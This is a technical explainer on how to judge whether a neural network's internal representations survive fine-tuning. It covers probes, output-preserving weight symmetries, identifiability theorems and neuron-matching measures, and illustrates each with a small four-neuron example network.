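# What it means for a learned representation to persist through fine-tuning

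## What does it mean for a representation to survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is further training of a neural network that has already learned something useful. A developer usually starts with a base model, such as a language model that has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text, and trains it on a narrower set of examples or towards a different goal. The resulting model, called the successor, has the same architecture but different weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

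A neural network computes many intermediate quantities between input and output, and some of them track recognisable things, such as whether a statement is true, whether a request is harmful, or whether a word is a noun. These representations persist if the fine-tuned model still has them. Researchers can reach opposite answers about the same pair of models because "the same representation" has several meanings, and in practice two models can share a representation in one sense but not in another.

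### Activations, neurons and directions

For a given input, each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, its *activation*. Each number is the value of one *neuron*. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of comparison methods, arranges activations in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Most comparisons start from two such matrices, one from each model, computed on the same inputs.

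An activation of D neurons is a point in a D-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a unit vector, and it may combine many neurons. A *subspace* is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen directions, so one direction gives a line and two give a plane. A *readout* is the set of weights that a later layer, or a classifier outside the network, uses to extract a quantity from an activation.

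Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, add each layer's output to a running sum called the *residual stream*. "Neuron" in a transformer usually means a hidden unit inside a layer's feed-forward block. A non-linear function acts on each of these units separately, so single units may matter in a way that single coordinates of the residual stream do not obviously matter. A coordinate system with this special status is called a *privileged basis*. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) ask whether each neuron means something or the information exists only at the level of the population.

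### Kinds of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning runs differ in which weights they can change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. A low-rank adapter keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, and BA can change the layer's output along at most eight directions.

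The other choice is where the training signal comes from. Instruction tuning, a common form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains on requests paired with good responses. Distillation trains on another model's outputs. Reinforcement learning samples the model's own outputs and raises the probability of those that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of better and worse responses.

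Developers often apply several of these methods in sequence, a process called post-training. OLMo-3 32B has four versions: the base model, and the model after SFT, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. G. and Lindsey (2026) examined it stage by stage in *From Simulation to Enaction*. OLMo-2 7B, one of the models in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), also comes in four versions. "Before fine-tuning" can therefore refer to any of several checkpoints. Despite their different names, the methods may have similar effects inside the model. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) compared base models with instruction-tuned models and with reasoning models distilled on long chains of thought, and found much the same pattern of change in the weight matrices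 of both.

### A network with four neurons

A very small network illustrates the difference between these notions. Each input has two properties, a concept c and an unrelated property n. Each property is +1 or −1, and all four combinations occur equally often. The hidden layer has four neurons with activations (c, n, 0, 0). The readout weights are (1, 0, 0, 0), so the output is the activation of neuron 1, which equals c.

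| c | n | Activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | −1 |

Neurons 3 and 4 are idle. Inputs that differ in one property are 2 apart in activation space, and inputs that differ in both are 2√2 (about 2.83) apart. The network's task is to output c.

### When an activation represents something

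In machine learning, "representation" often just means an intermediate activation. In that sense survival is trivial, since every fine-tuned model has activations of some kind. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) uses a stricter sense from the philosophy of cognitive science. Harding splits a system at some layer into an encoder below and a decoder above, and gives three criteria for saying that the activations at the split represent a property: they carry information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

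Harding motivates the last criterion with an imagined case in which BERT, an early transformer, is fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that this happens because some state inside the network marks "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the state represents part of speech and can be wrong about it.

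Each criterion needs a test. For information, Harding uses mutual information,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

which is the uncertainty about the property Z minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation h is known. A *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict Z from h, gives a bound on this quantity. Its expected loss is never lower than H(Z | h), so a probe with a low loss on new inputs is good evidence that the information is there. A failed probe proves less, because another classifier might have succeeded.

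To test whether a model uses the information that h bears about Z, we can reduce that information, leave h otherwise unchanged, and see whether performance gets worse. Reducing the information is hard because nobody knows in advance how the decoder extracts Z, so Harding requires the edit to reduce it for every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the decoder. Leaving h otherwise unchanged is also hard because one activation carries information about many properties, and an edit aimed at one can damage another.

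In the small network, the layer carries one bit of information about c and one bit about n. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes the information about c from the output, while setting neuron 2 to zero leaves the output unchanged. The layer therefore represents c but only carries information about n.

Large models also contain quantities like n. G. and Lindsey grouped the activations of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct by the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, which measures how spread out the prediction is. The group averages formed an orderly curve, from which the entropy is easy to decode. But pushing activations along the whole curve, a range of 0.93 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms), changed the output entropy by only 0.04 nats on chat text. When G. and Lindsey ran the same kind of test on surprise, which measures how unlikely the latest input token was, the output entropy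 changed by roughly as much as the curve would predict.

Philosophers disagree about the exact criteria. In *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four aspects: whether a state carries information, whether that information serves the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. The retina shows why format is a separate aspect. Its signals contain the identity of the object in view, but a linear decoder cannot extract that identity until the brain has processed the signals much further. Baker and colleagues treat the stricter and looser senses of "representation" as tools for different research questions, without ranking the stricter ones higher.

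Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, requires the information to enable robust behaviour, but deliberately does not require that behaviour to be successful. For example, someone who consistently holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round still has a map, even though they will reliably get lost.

Fine-tuning can produce this case in practice. Suppose it flips the readout of the small network to (−1, 0, 0, 0), so that the output is −c. Every answer is now wrong by the standard of the old task. Erasing c cannot make performance on that task worse, so a test based on a drop in that performance will not detect any use of c. Yet the fine-tuned network uses c as much as before to produce its new outputs. Harding's notion of representation is relative to a task, and fine-tuning often changes the task.

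### What a claim of persistence has to name

The claim that a representation persisted through fine-tuning is incomplete without the allowed transformations, the inputs, the tolerance and the comparison baseline. If R is the base model's activation matrix on the inputs X, and R′ is the fine-tuned model's, the complete claim is that some transformation φ from the allowed set T brings φ(R) within the tolerance ε of R′, and closer to R′ than the stated baseline would come.

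Whether a representation counts as unchanged depends on which transformations are allowed. Klabunde and colleagues define equivalence relative to a group of transformations and list six common groups: reordering the neurons, rotating or reflecting the space, scaling everything by one factor, applying any invertible linear map, adding a constant vector, and combining the last two. Allowing more transformations makes a claim of persistence easier to satisfy but less informative. For instance, when a layer has more neurons than there are test inputs, an invertible linear map can turn any full-rank representation into any other, so almost any two representations count as the same up to a linear map.

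If the set of admissible transformations is too small, it can miss a representation that is present. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that judges whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm first decides whether each pair matches. Earlier experiments found no sets of neurons that corresponded to these intermediate decisions. Rotating the hidden layer's space revealed them, with the causal effects that the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues conclude that the choice of admissible transformations depends on the purpose of the explanation.

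Whether a representation appears to survive fine-tuning can depend on the inputs used to test it. G. and Lindsey compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-70B on eight quantities connected with entropy and surprise. When both models processed the same web text, the directions for seven of the eight roughly agreed, with cosine similarities from 0.33 to 0.74 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). When the instruct model processed its own chat responses instead, all eight cosine similarities with the base model were negative. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation, was still 0.79 or above for six of the eight. Depending on the inputs and the measure, one could therefore conclude from the same two models that the representations were kept, lost, or kept up to rotation. The last conclusion is the least certain, because G. and Lindsey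 report a CKA of only 0.2 to 0.5 in their main text and the higher figures in an appendix.

Two reasonable choices of tolerance can give different answers about whether a representation survived fine-tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) mapped where Llama-3.1-8B stores factual knowledge. While the model processed a false statement, they replaced the activation at one layer and one token with the activation from a matching true statement, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". They repeated this at every position to make a map for each model. Across seven datasets, the maps of the base and instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher, and Du and colleagues concluded that post-training has little influence on storage locations. However, on two of those datasets, the largest difference at a single position was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The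 maps therefore easily meet a standard based on the overall pattern, but would fail one that required a close match at every position.

The baseline is the score we should expect if nothing of interest had persisted. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) treats the width and depth of networks as confounders of raw similarity scores, and corrects for them by repeatedly shuffling how the inputs of one network are matched to those of the other and recomputing the score. In the small network, neuron 1 has a correlation of 1 with itself in an identical successor on the four inputs. If we shuffle the successor's rows at random, the correlation is still 1 in one shuffle out of six, so a perfect score on four inputs is weak evidence of persistence.

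Shuffling rules out little besides chance. A stricter baseline measures how much the directions differ when the weights stay the same. G. and Lindsey held the instruct model and the chat format fixed and replaced the model's own responses with another model's. The directions from the two sets of responses were nearly as unrelated as those from the base and instruct models. Much of the apparent effect of fine-tuning may therefore come from differences in the kind of text.

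### Four notions of persistence

Each notion fills in the form differently. The inputs have to be named afresh every time.

*Coordinate-wise persistence* means that the same individual neurons carry the representation before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may rescale each neuron but not mix neurons together. A natural tolerance is a minimum correlation between each neuron and its counterpart, with the correlations between mismatched neurons as the baseline.

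*Subspace persistence* means that the representation occupies the same subspace after fine-tuning, even if it uses different directions within it. This definition allows any invertible linear map within the subspace. The tolerance is the largest angle allowed between the old and new subspaces, and the baseline is the angle between random subspaces of the same dimension.

*Geometric persistence* means that fine-tuning preserves the distances and angles between different inputs' activations, even if the activations themselves move. It allows rotation and reflection, and usually uniform rescaling. The similarity score between the activations before and after fine-tuning must reach a minimum, and the usual baseline is the score with shuffled inputs.

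*Functional persistence* concerns what a reader can get out of the activation, or what the network does with it. It covers four different claims:

1. *Same output.* The successor's outputs match the base model's within the tolerance, and any internal change is allowed. The baseline is the agreement between unrelated models that do the same task.
2. *Readable by a new reader.* A refitted probe, trained afresh on the successor's activations, recovers the property to a stated accuracy. With a linear probe, any invertible linear map is allowed. A probe trained on shuffled labels gives the baseline.
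3. *Readable by the old reader.* A frozen probe, trained on the base model and applied unchanged, still recovers the property. The only changes allowed are those that leave this probe's answers within the tolerance. Its accuracy on the base model is the score to match, and guessing is the floor.
4. *Causally used.* Altering the part of the activation that carries the property alters the successor's output as predicted. The part may lie anywhere, provided that the experimenter can find it. The usual method is an interchange intervention, which replaces that part with its value from another input, and an edit of the same size elsewhere in the activation serves as the baseline.

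Four successors of the small network show that some of these claims can hold while others fail. "Plane" means the plane of neurons 1 and 2, and the old reader is a frozen probe that outputs the sign of neuron 1.

| | Stretched | Turned | Moved | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | (3c, n, 0, 0) | ((c+n)/√2, (c−n)/√2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, c, n) | (c, n, 0, 0) |
| Readout | (1/3, 0, 0, 0) | (1/√2, 1/√2, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
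| Same neurons | yes | no | no | yes |
| Same plane | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Same geometry | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Same output | yes | yes | yes | no |
| New reader | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Old reader | yes | on half the inputs | no | yes |
| c causally used | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the turned successor, neuron 1 has the value (c+n)/√2, which is zero whenever c and n differ, so the old reader gives no answer for half of the inputs. Whether the subspace survives also depends on which subspace is meant. The plane is unchanged, but the line that carries c alone has rotated by 45 degrees.

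The disconnected successor keeps every activation exactly but loses the behaviour, so no comparison of that hidden layer could detect the loss. Scores of overall geometry can also make the opposite error and count changes that have no consequence. Half of the variation in the small network's hidden layer comes from n, which has no effect on the output. A successor with the activation (c, 0, 0, 0) would lose that half of the variation but nothing that the network uses. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, uses the term "behavioural null space" for the span of directions that have no effect on the output, and argues for comparing networks by transferring activity between them and checking the resulting behaviour.

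Whether a representation still works when its activations are moved into another network also depends on the direction of the transfer. Du and colleagues found that activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, while transfers the other way often failed. They infer that the old knowledge representations still function after post-training and that new ones have developed beside them.

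The stretched, turned and moved successors all have different activations from the original but exactly the same output, because the readout changed to match. A change in activations together with the matching change in the readout is called a *compensated change*. Brown and colleagues point out that in a network of two linear layers, every rotation of the hidden layer can be compensated by a change in the second layer's weights.

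## Which internal changes leave the output unchanged?

If a network has no non-linear functions, the next layer can compensate for any invertible linear change to a hidden layer, and not only for a rotation. Let the hidden layer be h = W₁x and the output W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ multiplies every hidden activation by the invertible matrix Q. If the readout W₂ also changes to W₂Q⁻¹, the output is

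W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x,

which is the same as before for every input x.

In the small network, Q can rotate the plane of neurons 1 and 2 by 45 degrees and leave neurons 3 and 4 unchanged. The activation (c, n, 0, 0) becomes ((c−n)/√2, (c+n)/√2, 0, 0), and the readout becomes (1/√2, 1/√2, 0, 0). The output is (c−n)/2 + (c+n)/2 = c.

| c | n | Activation before | Activation after | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
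| +1 | +1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, √2, 0, 0) | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | (1, −1, 0, 0) | (√2, 0, 0, 0) | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | (−√2, 0, 0, 0) | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, 0, 0) | (0, −√2, 0, 0) | −1 |

This is the turned successor from the previous section with neurons 1 and 2 swapped, so the distances between inputs stay the same.

Other choices of Q also distort the geometry. Suppose Q adds 5n to neuron 1, so that the activation is (c+5n, n, 0, 0). The readout (1, −5, 0, 0) subtracts the 5n, so the output is still c. Inputs that differ only in n are now about 10.2 apart instead of 2. The sign of neuron 1 now equals n for every input, so a frozen probe that used this sign to detect c would detect n instead.

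### Changes that real architectures allow

Most networks apply a non-linear function to each neuron between one weight matrix and the next, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The next layer can compensate for Q only if some matrix B satisfies ReLU(Qz) = B ReLU(z) for every z, in which case it compensates by undoing B. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for ReLU, the matrices Q with this property are those that reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. For the sigmoid function, which maps every value to between 0 and 1, only reordering works.

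Positive scaling is harmless because ReLU(3z) = 3 ReLU(z). Rotation mixes the neurons before ReLU discards the negative values, so it changes which information ReLU discards. Suppose the small network applies ReLU to c and n. Its four inputs then have the values (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) on neurons 1 and 2. A readout that doubles neuron 1 and subtracts 1 gives c. If we rotate the values by 45 degrees clockwise before ReLU, both inputs with n = −1 end up at (0, 0). They have different values of c, so no readout can recover c for both. An anticlockwise rotation keeps c but merges the two inputs with c = −1, so n cannot be recovered for them.

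The next layer could undo a rotation applied after ReLU, but changing the weights before ReLU cannot, in general, produce such a rotation. *GaugeQuant* (2026) makes a similar point about the feed-forward blocks of language models, where the weights cannot fully absorb a rotation of the hidden units.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the difference in a small image classifier that was about 87% accurate. They transformed one layer, froze it and every layer before it, and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data). The classifier lost much less accuracy after a random reordering and positive rescaling than after a random rotation. Brown and colleagues likewise found that retraining could not undo random rotations, which is one sign that individual neurons matter in such layers.

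Many language models use a gated feed-forward block, in which each hidden unit is the product of a non-linear "gate" value and a linear "up" value. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives the compensated change for this design, which multiplies a unit's up weights by some factor and divides its outgoing weights by the same factor. Because the up value is linear, the factor can be negative, so a unit can reverse its sign without changing the block's output.

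A transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the output if the model uses root-mean-square (RMS) normalisation and its weights are adjusted to match. No non-linear function acts on the stream's individual coordinates, but many models normalise the stream before each block reads it. RMS normalisation divides an activation by its overall size, which a rotation does not change, so rotating and normalising give the same result in either order. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that a whole transformer with this normalisation can therefore work in rotated coordinates. The embedding matrix and every matrix that writes to the stream produce rotated vectors, and every matrix that reads from the stream first undoes the rotation. Specifying such a rotation for a 4,096-dimensional stream takes about 8.4 million numbers, none of which affects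 the output.

The normalisation step usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, which does not commute with rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues first moved these scales into the next weight matrix, and treated the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, in a similar way. They then used the freedom to rotate to compress models. They rotated the stream to its principal components and deleted the least important ones, which removed up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B while keeping 99% of its zero-shot performance.

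The whole residual stream has to share one rotation because each block adds its output to what is already there. To use a different rotation at each block, Ashkboos and colleagues had to insert an extra matrix into the connection that carries the stream past the block. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of existing weights but does not add such matrices, so it cannot rotate the stream differently at each block and leave the output exactly unchanged.

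The query and key weights of an attention head can also change without affecting its output. The head decides how much one position attends to another by taking the dot product of a query W_Q x and a key W_K y, where x and y are the activations at the two positions. This score depends on the weights only through the product W_QᵀW_K. For any invertible matrix M, we can therefore replace W_Q with M⁻ᵀW_Q and W_K with MW_K without changing any score, as *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) sets out. Comparing only the query weights before and after fine-tuning can thus show a large change in a head that still computes the same scores.

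Rotary position embedding (RoPE), a common way to encode word order, removes most of this freedom. It rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on position. M must commute with all these rotations, which leaves one rotation and one positive rescaling for each pair. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), this reduces the freedom in a head of D dimensions from D² numbers to D, or from 16,384 to 128 when D is 128. In models where several query heads share the same keys, the whole group must change together.

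RoPE does not affect the value vectors, the content that a head copies from other positions. The head takes a weighted average of them and passes it through an output matrix. An invertible change to the values therefore leaves the head's output exactly the same if the output matrix undoes it.

### What equal outputs imply about the final layer

A compensated change guarantees equal outputs, but two models can have equal outputs without differing by a compensated change. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) studies when two attention layers compute the same function. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, if two models have equal output scores, their final-layer activations are related by an invertible linear map.

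Let γ(x) be the final activation, with d entries, and let Λ be the readout matrix, with one row per possible output. The scores are Λγ(x). In a language model, these scores are the logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A second model has the activation γ*(x), also with d entries, and the readout Λ*. Theorem 2.1 needs the following conditions:

- The scores are equal, Λ*γ*(x) = Λγ(x), for every input x in the comparison.
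- The activations γ(x) span all d dimensions.
- Both readout matrices have rank d, so that moving the activation in any direction changes at least one score.

There is then exactly one invertible matrix A such that

γ*(x) = A⁻ᵀγ(x) and Λ* = ΛAᵀ.

The proof starts with d linearly independent rows of Λ, stacked into a square matrix L. Because the activations span the space, the matching rows of Λ* are also independent and form an invertible matrix L*. Since the scores are equal, L*γ*(x) = Lγ(x). Therefore γ*(x) = L*⁻¹Lγ(x), where the matrix L*⁻¹L is the same for every input.

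The small network does not satisfy the conditions on span and rank. Its activations span only a plane in a four-dimensional space, and its readout has a single row, so (c, 0, 0, 0) can replace (c, n, 0, 0) without changing the output, although no invertible map removes n. If the network had only neurons 1 and 2 and had to output both c and n, the conditions would hold and n could not disappear. A language model usually has far more vocabulary tokens than entries in its final activation, so its readout plausibly has rank d.

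Lee and Kondor extend the theorem to models that turn scores into probabilities. Two models with equal probabilities can have scores that differ by a constant added to all of them, but an invertible linear map still relates their activations if the differences between the readout rows span the space. If the readout has a bias term, the activations may also shift by a constant vector.

The approximate version is more relevant to fine-tuning, which rarely leaves every score the same. If the scores of two models differ by at most ε (as a root mean square over inputs), some linear map aligns their final activations with an error of at most ε/σ. Here σ is the smallest singular value of the second model's readout, which is how much the scores change when the activations move one unit in the direction that affects the scores least. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.01, the bound allows an error of 10, which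 may be as large as the activations. The guarantee is also weak where fine-tuning was meant to change the output, since ε is large there.

The theorem does not apply to earlier layers because non-linear computation separates them from the scores. Suppose two networks must both output the positive and negative parts of a number x, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). One network keeps x at an early layer and splits it later, while the other splits it immediately and passes both parts along. Their final activations can be identical even though no linear map turns the x in the first network's early layer into the two parts in the second's. Lee and Kondor expect the symmetries of middle layers to be weaker, richer or only approximate. Extending their proof would require showing how the later computation constrains each earlier layer.

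### How much a representation can vary

Even where the theorem applies, an invertible linear relation may preserve very little. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) describe every setting of the weights that minimises the training error of a two-layer linear network. One of their networks had 16 hidden neurons and learned to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories. They found weights that solved this task and made the items' hidden activations together form the shape of an elephant.

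This does not contradict Lee and Kondor, because an invertible linear relation rules out very little when there are no more inputs than neurons.

Braun and colleagues classify the solutions by the hidden layer's similarity matrix, which contains the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs. A representation is *task-agnostic*, like the elephant, if this matrix differs between equally good weight settings. It is *task-specific* if the training data alone determine the matrix. Task-specific representations arise when a solution also minimises the total size of either the two weight matrices or the hidden activations and readout weights together. These representations can still be rotated or reflected, because neither operation changes the dot products.

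The small network is task-agnostic in this sense because the dot product of two inputs' activations is c₁c₂ + n₁n₂, although the task is only to output c. Adding 5n to neuron 1 changes the dot products but not the output. Braun and colleagues' general formula covers such cases because it allows a hidden layer to contain irrelevant input, even mixed into the neurons that carry relevant input, as long as the readout cancels it.

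Braun and colleagues tested how this freedom affects standard comparisons by letting networks wander randomly among solutions to a small regression task. The networks had 6 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and 2 outputs, and each walk had 100 steps. The outputs on the training data stayed correct throughout, but a linear decoder that was optimal for the hidden layer at the start of the walk quickly became inaccurate at later steps. This can happen even when the representation is task-specific, because the decoder depends on directions that can still rotate.

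The correlation between two networks' similarity matrices stayed constant along the walk when both networks had the same kind of task-specific solution. In comparisons with a task-agnostic solution, it fluctuated unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. Braun and colleagues also used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activations from another's. The accuracy of these predictions depended more on the type of solution than on whether the networks computed the same function. Task-agnostic activations predicted others well because they also contained irrelevant input, so networks that computed different functions could still score highly.

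### Noise and the choice of solution

Braun and colleagues asked what might favour task-specific solutions, given that other solutions fit the training data equally well. Good performance on new data does not favour them, because the outputs depend only on the product W₂W₁, and many different hidden layers give the same product.

Input noise does not favour them either, for the same reason. If ξ is random noise added to x, the output changes by W₂W₁ξ, so the expected extra loss is proportional to the squared size of W₂W₁, whatever the hidden layer looks like. Robustness to input noise only reduces the network's response to input directions that never occurred in training.

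Noise in the weights has a different effect because it acts on each layer separately. Adding noise Ξ₁ to the first layer and Ξ₂ to the readout gives

(W₂ + Ξ₂)(W₁ + Ξ₁)x = W₂W₁x + Ξ₂h + W₂Ξ₁x + Ξ₂Ξ₁x.

The term Ξ₂h grows with the hidden activations, and W₂Ξ₁x grows with the readout weights. For suitably scaled noise, and apart from a constant, the expected loss is the sum of the squared hidden activations and the squared readout weights, divided by twice the number of examples, and only task-specific solutions minimise it.

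We can apply this formula to the small network if we treat c and n as its inputs. All the versions below have the same product W₂W₁ = (1, 0), so input noise affects them equally.

| Activation | Readout | Squared activations, all inputs | Squared readout | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (c, n, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| ((c−n)/√2, (c+n)/√2, 0, 0) | (1/√2, 1/√2, 0, 0) | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| (c+5n, n, 0, 0) | (1, −5, 0, 0) | 108 | 26 | 134 |
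| (c/√2, 0, 0, 0) | (√2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The last version has the smallest possible sum. It drops n, which adds activation without helping the output, and balances the size of the activation against the size of the readout. The original network and its rotation have the same sum, so weight noise does not favour particular neurons. Weight noise does heavily penalise the version with 5n, because small errors in large weights no longer cancel.

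### How far the linear results carry over

No one has fully described the equally good solutions of general non-linear networks, even those with two layers. Braun and colleagues therefore tested particular changes in a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. They altered its hidden layer until the activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. This result is weaker than the linear one because the scores behind the predictions and the predictions for new images could still change.

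They also made changes that preserve the output exactly. Besides rescaling neurons, they added neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and no outgoing weights, and they duplicated neurons while halving the outgoing weights of both copies. They also changed the network's response only to input directions that do not occur in the data. Output-preserving changes like these were enough to make the similarity matrix task-agnostic.

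The noise results largely carried over. Input noise harmed only the networks whose response to unseen input directions had changed. Weight noise harmed the rescaled and enlarged networks more than the originals, although duplication helped a little because the noise partly averaged out. These tests cover one small type of network, and some of the changes add neurons, which fine-tuning normally does not do. A network of fixed size can change in similar ways only if it already has idle or redundant neurons, such as neurons 3 and 4 in the small network.

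Real networks also differ in ways that the exact symmetries of ReLU do not explain. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, trained from a different random start. When the connection could only reorder and positively rescale neurons, the drop in accuracy was below about 10% at most ReLU layers. An unrestricted linear connection did noticeably better, so reordering and rescaling did not account for all the differences between the two networks.

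### Possible changes and the changes that fine-tuning makes

These results concern which networks have the same output, but they don't establish which of those networks fine-tuning will produce. Braun and colleagues set aside how a network reaches a solution, and their random walk is not a model of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them in small steps.

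Some equivalent solutions may be impossible to reach from that starting point. In the previous section's moved successor, c and n are in neurons 3 and 4. Suppose these neurons' incoming and outgoing weights all start at zero. In a linear network, the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, and the gradient for its outgoing weights is proportional to its activation. Both gradients are zero here, so gradient descent never changes these neurons, whatever the new task is.

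Neurons 1 and 2 do change, but gradually. Suppose we fine-tune the small network to output n instead of c, using gradient descent on half the mean squared error with a learning rate of 0.1. After one step, the activation is (0.9c + 0.1n, n, 0, 0) and the readout is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). The sign of neuron 1 still equals c for every input.

The loss stays constant along a compensated change, so its gradient has no component in that direction. A small step of plain gradient descent therefore does not tend to rotate a representation just because the rotation would leave the output unchanged. Weight decay can still cause such movement, because it shrinks the weights and so favours some equivalent solutions over others. Optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight can too, because they do not follow the gradient exactly.

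Two base models that compute the same function can change differently under the same fine-tuning if their starting weights differ. As *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out, multiplying an attention head's query weights by a factor and dividing its key weights by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, but it divides the gradient of the query weights by that factor and multiplies the gradient of the key weights by it.

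Some evidence suggests that shared weights keep neurons aligned. Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first blocks into a second network and froze them, then trained the second network's remaining layers from a new random start. Sharing only two blocks made the neurons of the two networks correlate much more closely. A fine-tuned model starts with all of its base model's weights, which should keep their neurons even more closely aligned, but full fine-tuning freezes none of those weights.

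## Do the same neurons carry the representation afterwards?

The most direct check is to run the same inputs through both models and compare each neuron in the base model with the neuron at the same position in the fine-tuned model. The answer can change if we also search the rest of the layer for each neuron's closest match.

### Measures that compare single neurons

*Same-index correlation* is the correlation between the activations of neuron i in the base model and neuron i in the successor over a set of inputs. It doesn't change with a neuron's average value or scale, so a neuron whose activations all triple still scores 1.

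To measure *top-k overlap* for a property, we rank the neurons in each model by how strongly they respond to it, take the k highest from each, and count the neuron positions that appear in both sets. Some studies report the fraction s of each set that is shared. Others report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared neurons by the number that appear in either set. Because both sets contain k neurons, the Jaccard index equals s/(2 − s), so two sets that share half their neurons score only 0.33. Two random sets that each contain 5% of a model's neurons share about 5% of their members.

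*Best one-to-one matching* allows neurons to have changed places. It pairs every neuron in one network with exactly one neuron in the other so that the total difference is as small as possible. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, write this distance as

d(X, Y) = min_P ‖X − YP‖,

where X and Y are the two activation matrices, centred and scaled to the same overall size, P reorders the columns of Y, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A layer with N neurons has N! possible orderings, but standard assignment algorithms find the best one without trying them all. The best-match correlation is the highest average correlation between paired neurons that any such pairing achieves.

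*Soft matching distance* extends this idea to networks of different sizes. Each of the N_x neurons in one network has a weight of 1/N_x, which we may divide among the N_y neurons of the other network as long as each of those ends up with 1/N_y. If P_ij is the amount that goes from neuron i to neuron j, the distance is

d_soft(X, Y) = √(min_P Σ_ij P_ij ‖x_i − y_j‖²).

For two networks of equal size, the soft-matching distance is the one-to-one distance divided by √N. Fine-tuning normally keeps every layer's width, so soft matching is mostly useful when a developer also prunes the successor or distils it into a narrower network. Khosla and Williams show that a simpler method, which pairs each neuron with its most similar partner and lets several neurons share a partner, can mislead. Suppose one network has a single neuron with the value c, another has a single neuron with the value n, and a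 third has both. Under the simpler method, the first two networks each score a perfect 1 against the third, although they are uncorrelated with each other. Soft matching gives each of them 0.5.

The following table shows these measures for successors of the small network. The correlations exclude idle neurons because their output is constant, and correlation with a constant is undefined.

| Successor | Activation | Same-index correlation, neurons 1 and 2 | Best-match correlation | One-to-one distance |
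|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretched | (3c, n, 0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Swapped | (n, c, 0, 0) | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Turned | ((c+n)/√2, (c−n)/√2, 0, 0) | 0.71 and −0.71 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Moved | (0, 0, c, n) | undefined | 1 | 0 |

Swapping neurons 1 and 2 reduces the same-index correlation to 0, because c and n are unrelated, but the best matching restores a correlation of 1. After the 45-degree rotation, each new neuron is an equal mixture of c and n, so its correlation with either has magnitude 1/√2, or about 0.71, whichever way the neurons are matched.

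Top-k overlap can change abruptly when the representation has barely changed. If we rotate the plane by 44 degrees, neuron 1 still responds to c more strongly than neuron 2 does. At 46 degrees neuron 2 responds more strongly, and the overlap between the old and new top-1 sets falls from 1 to 0.

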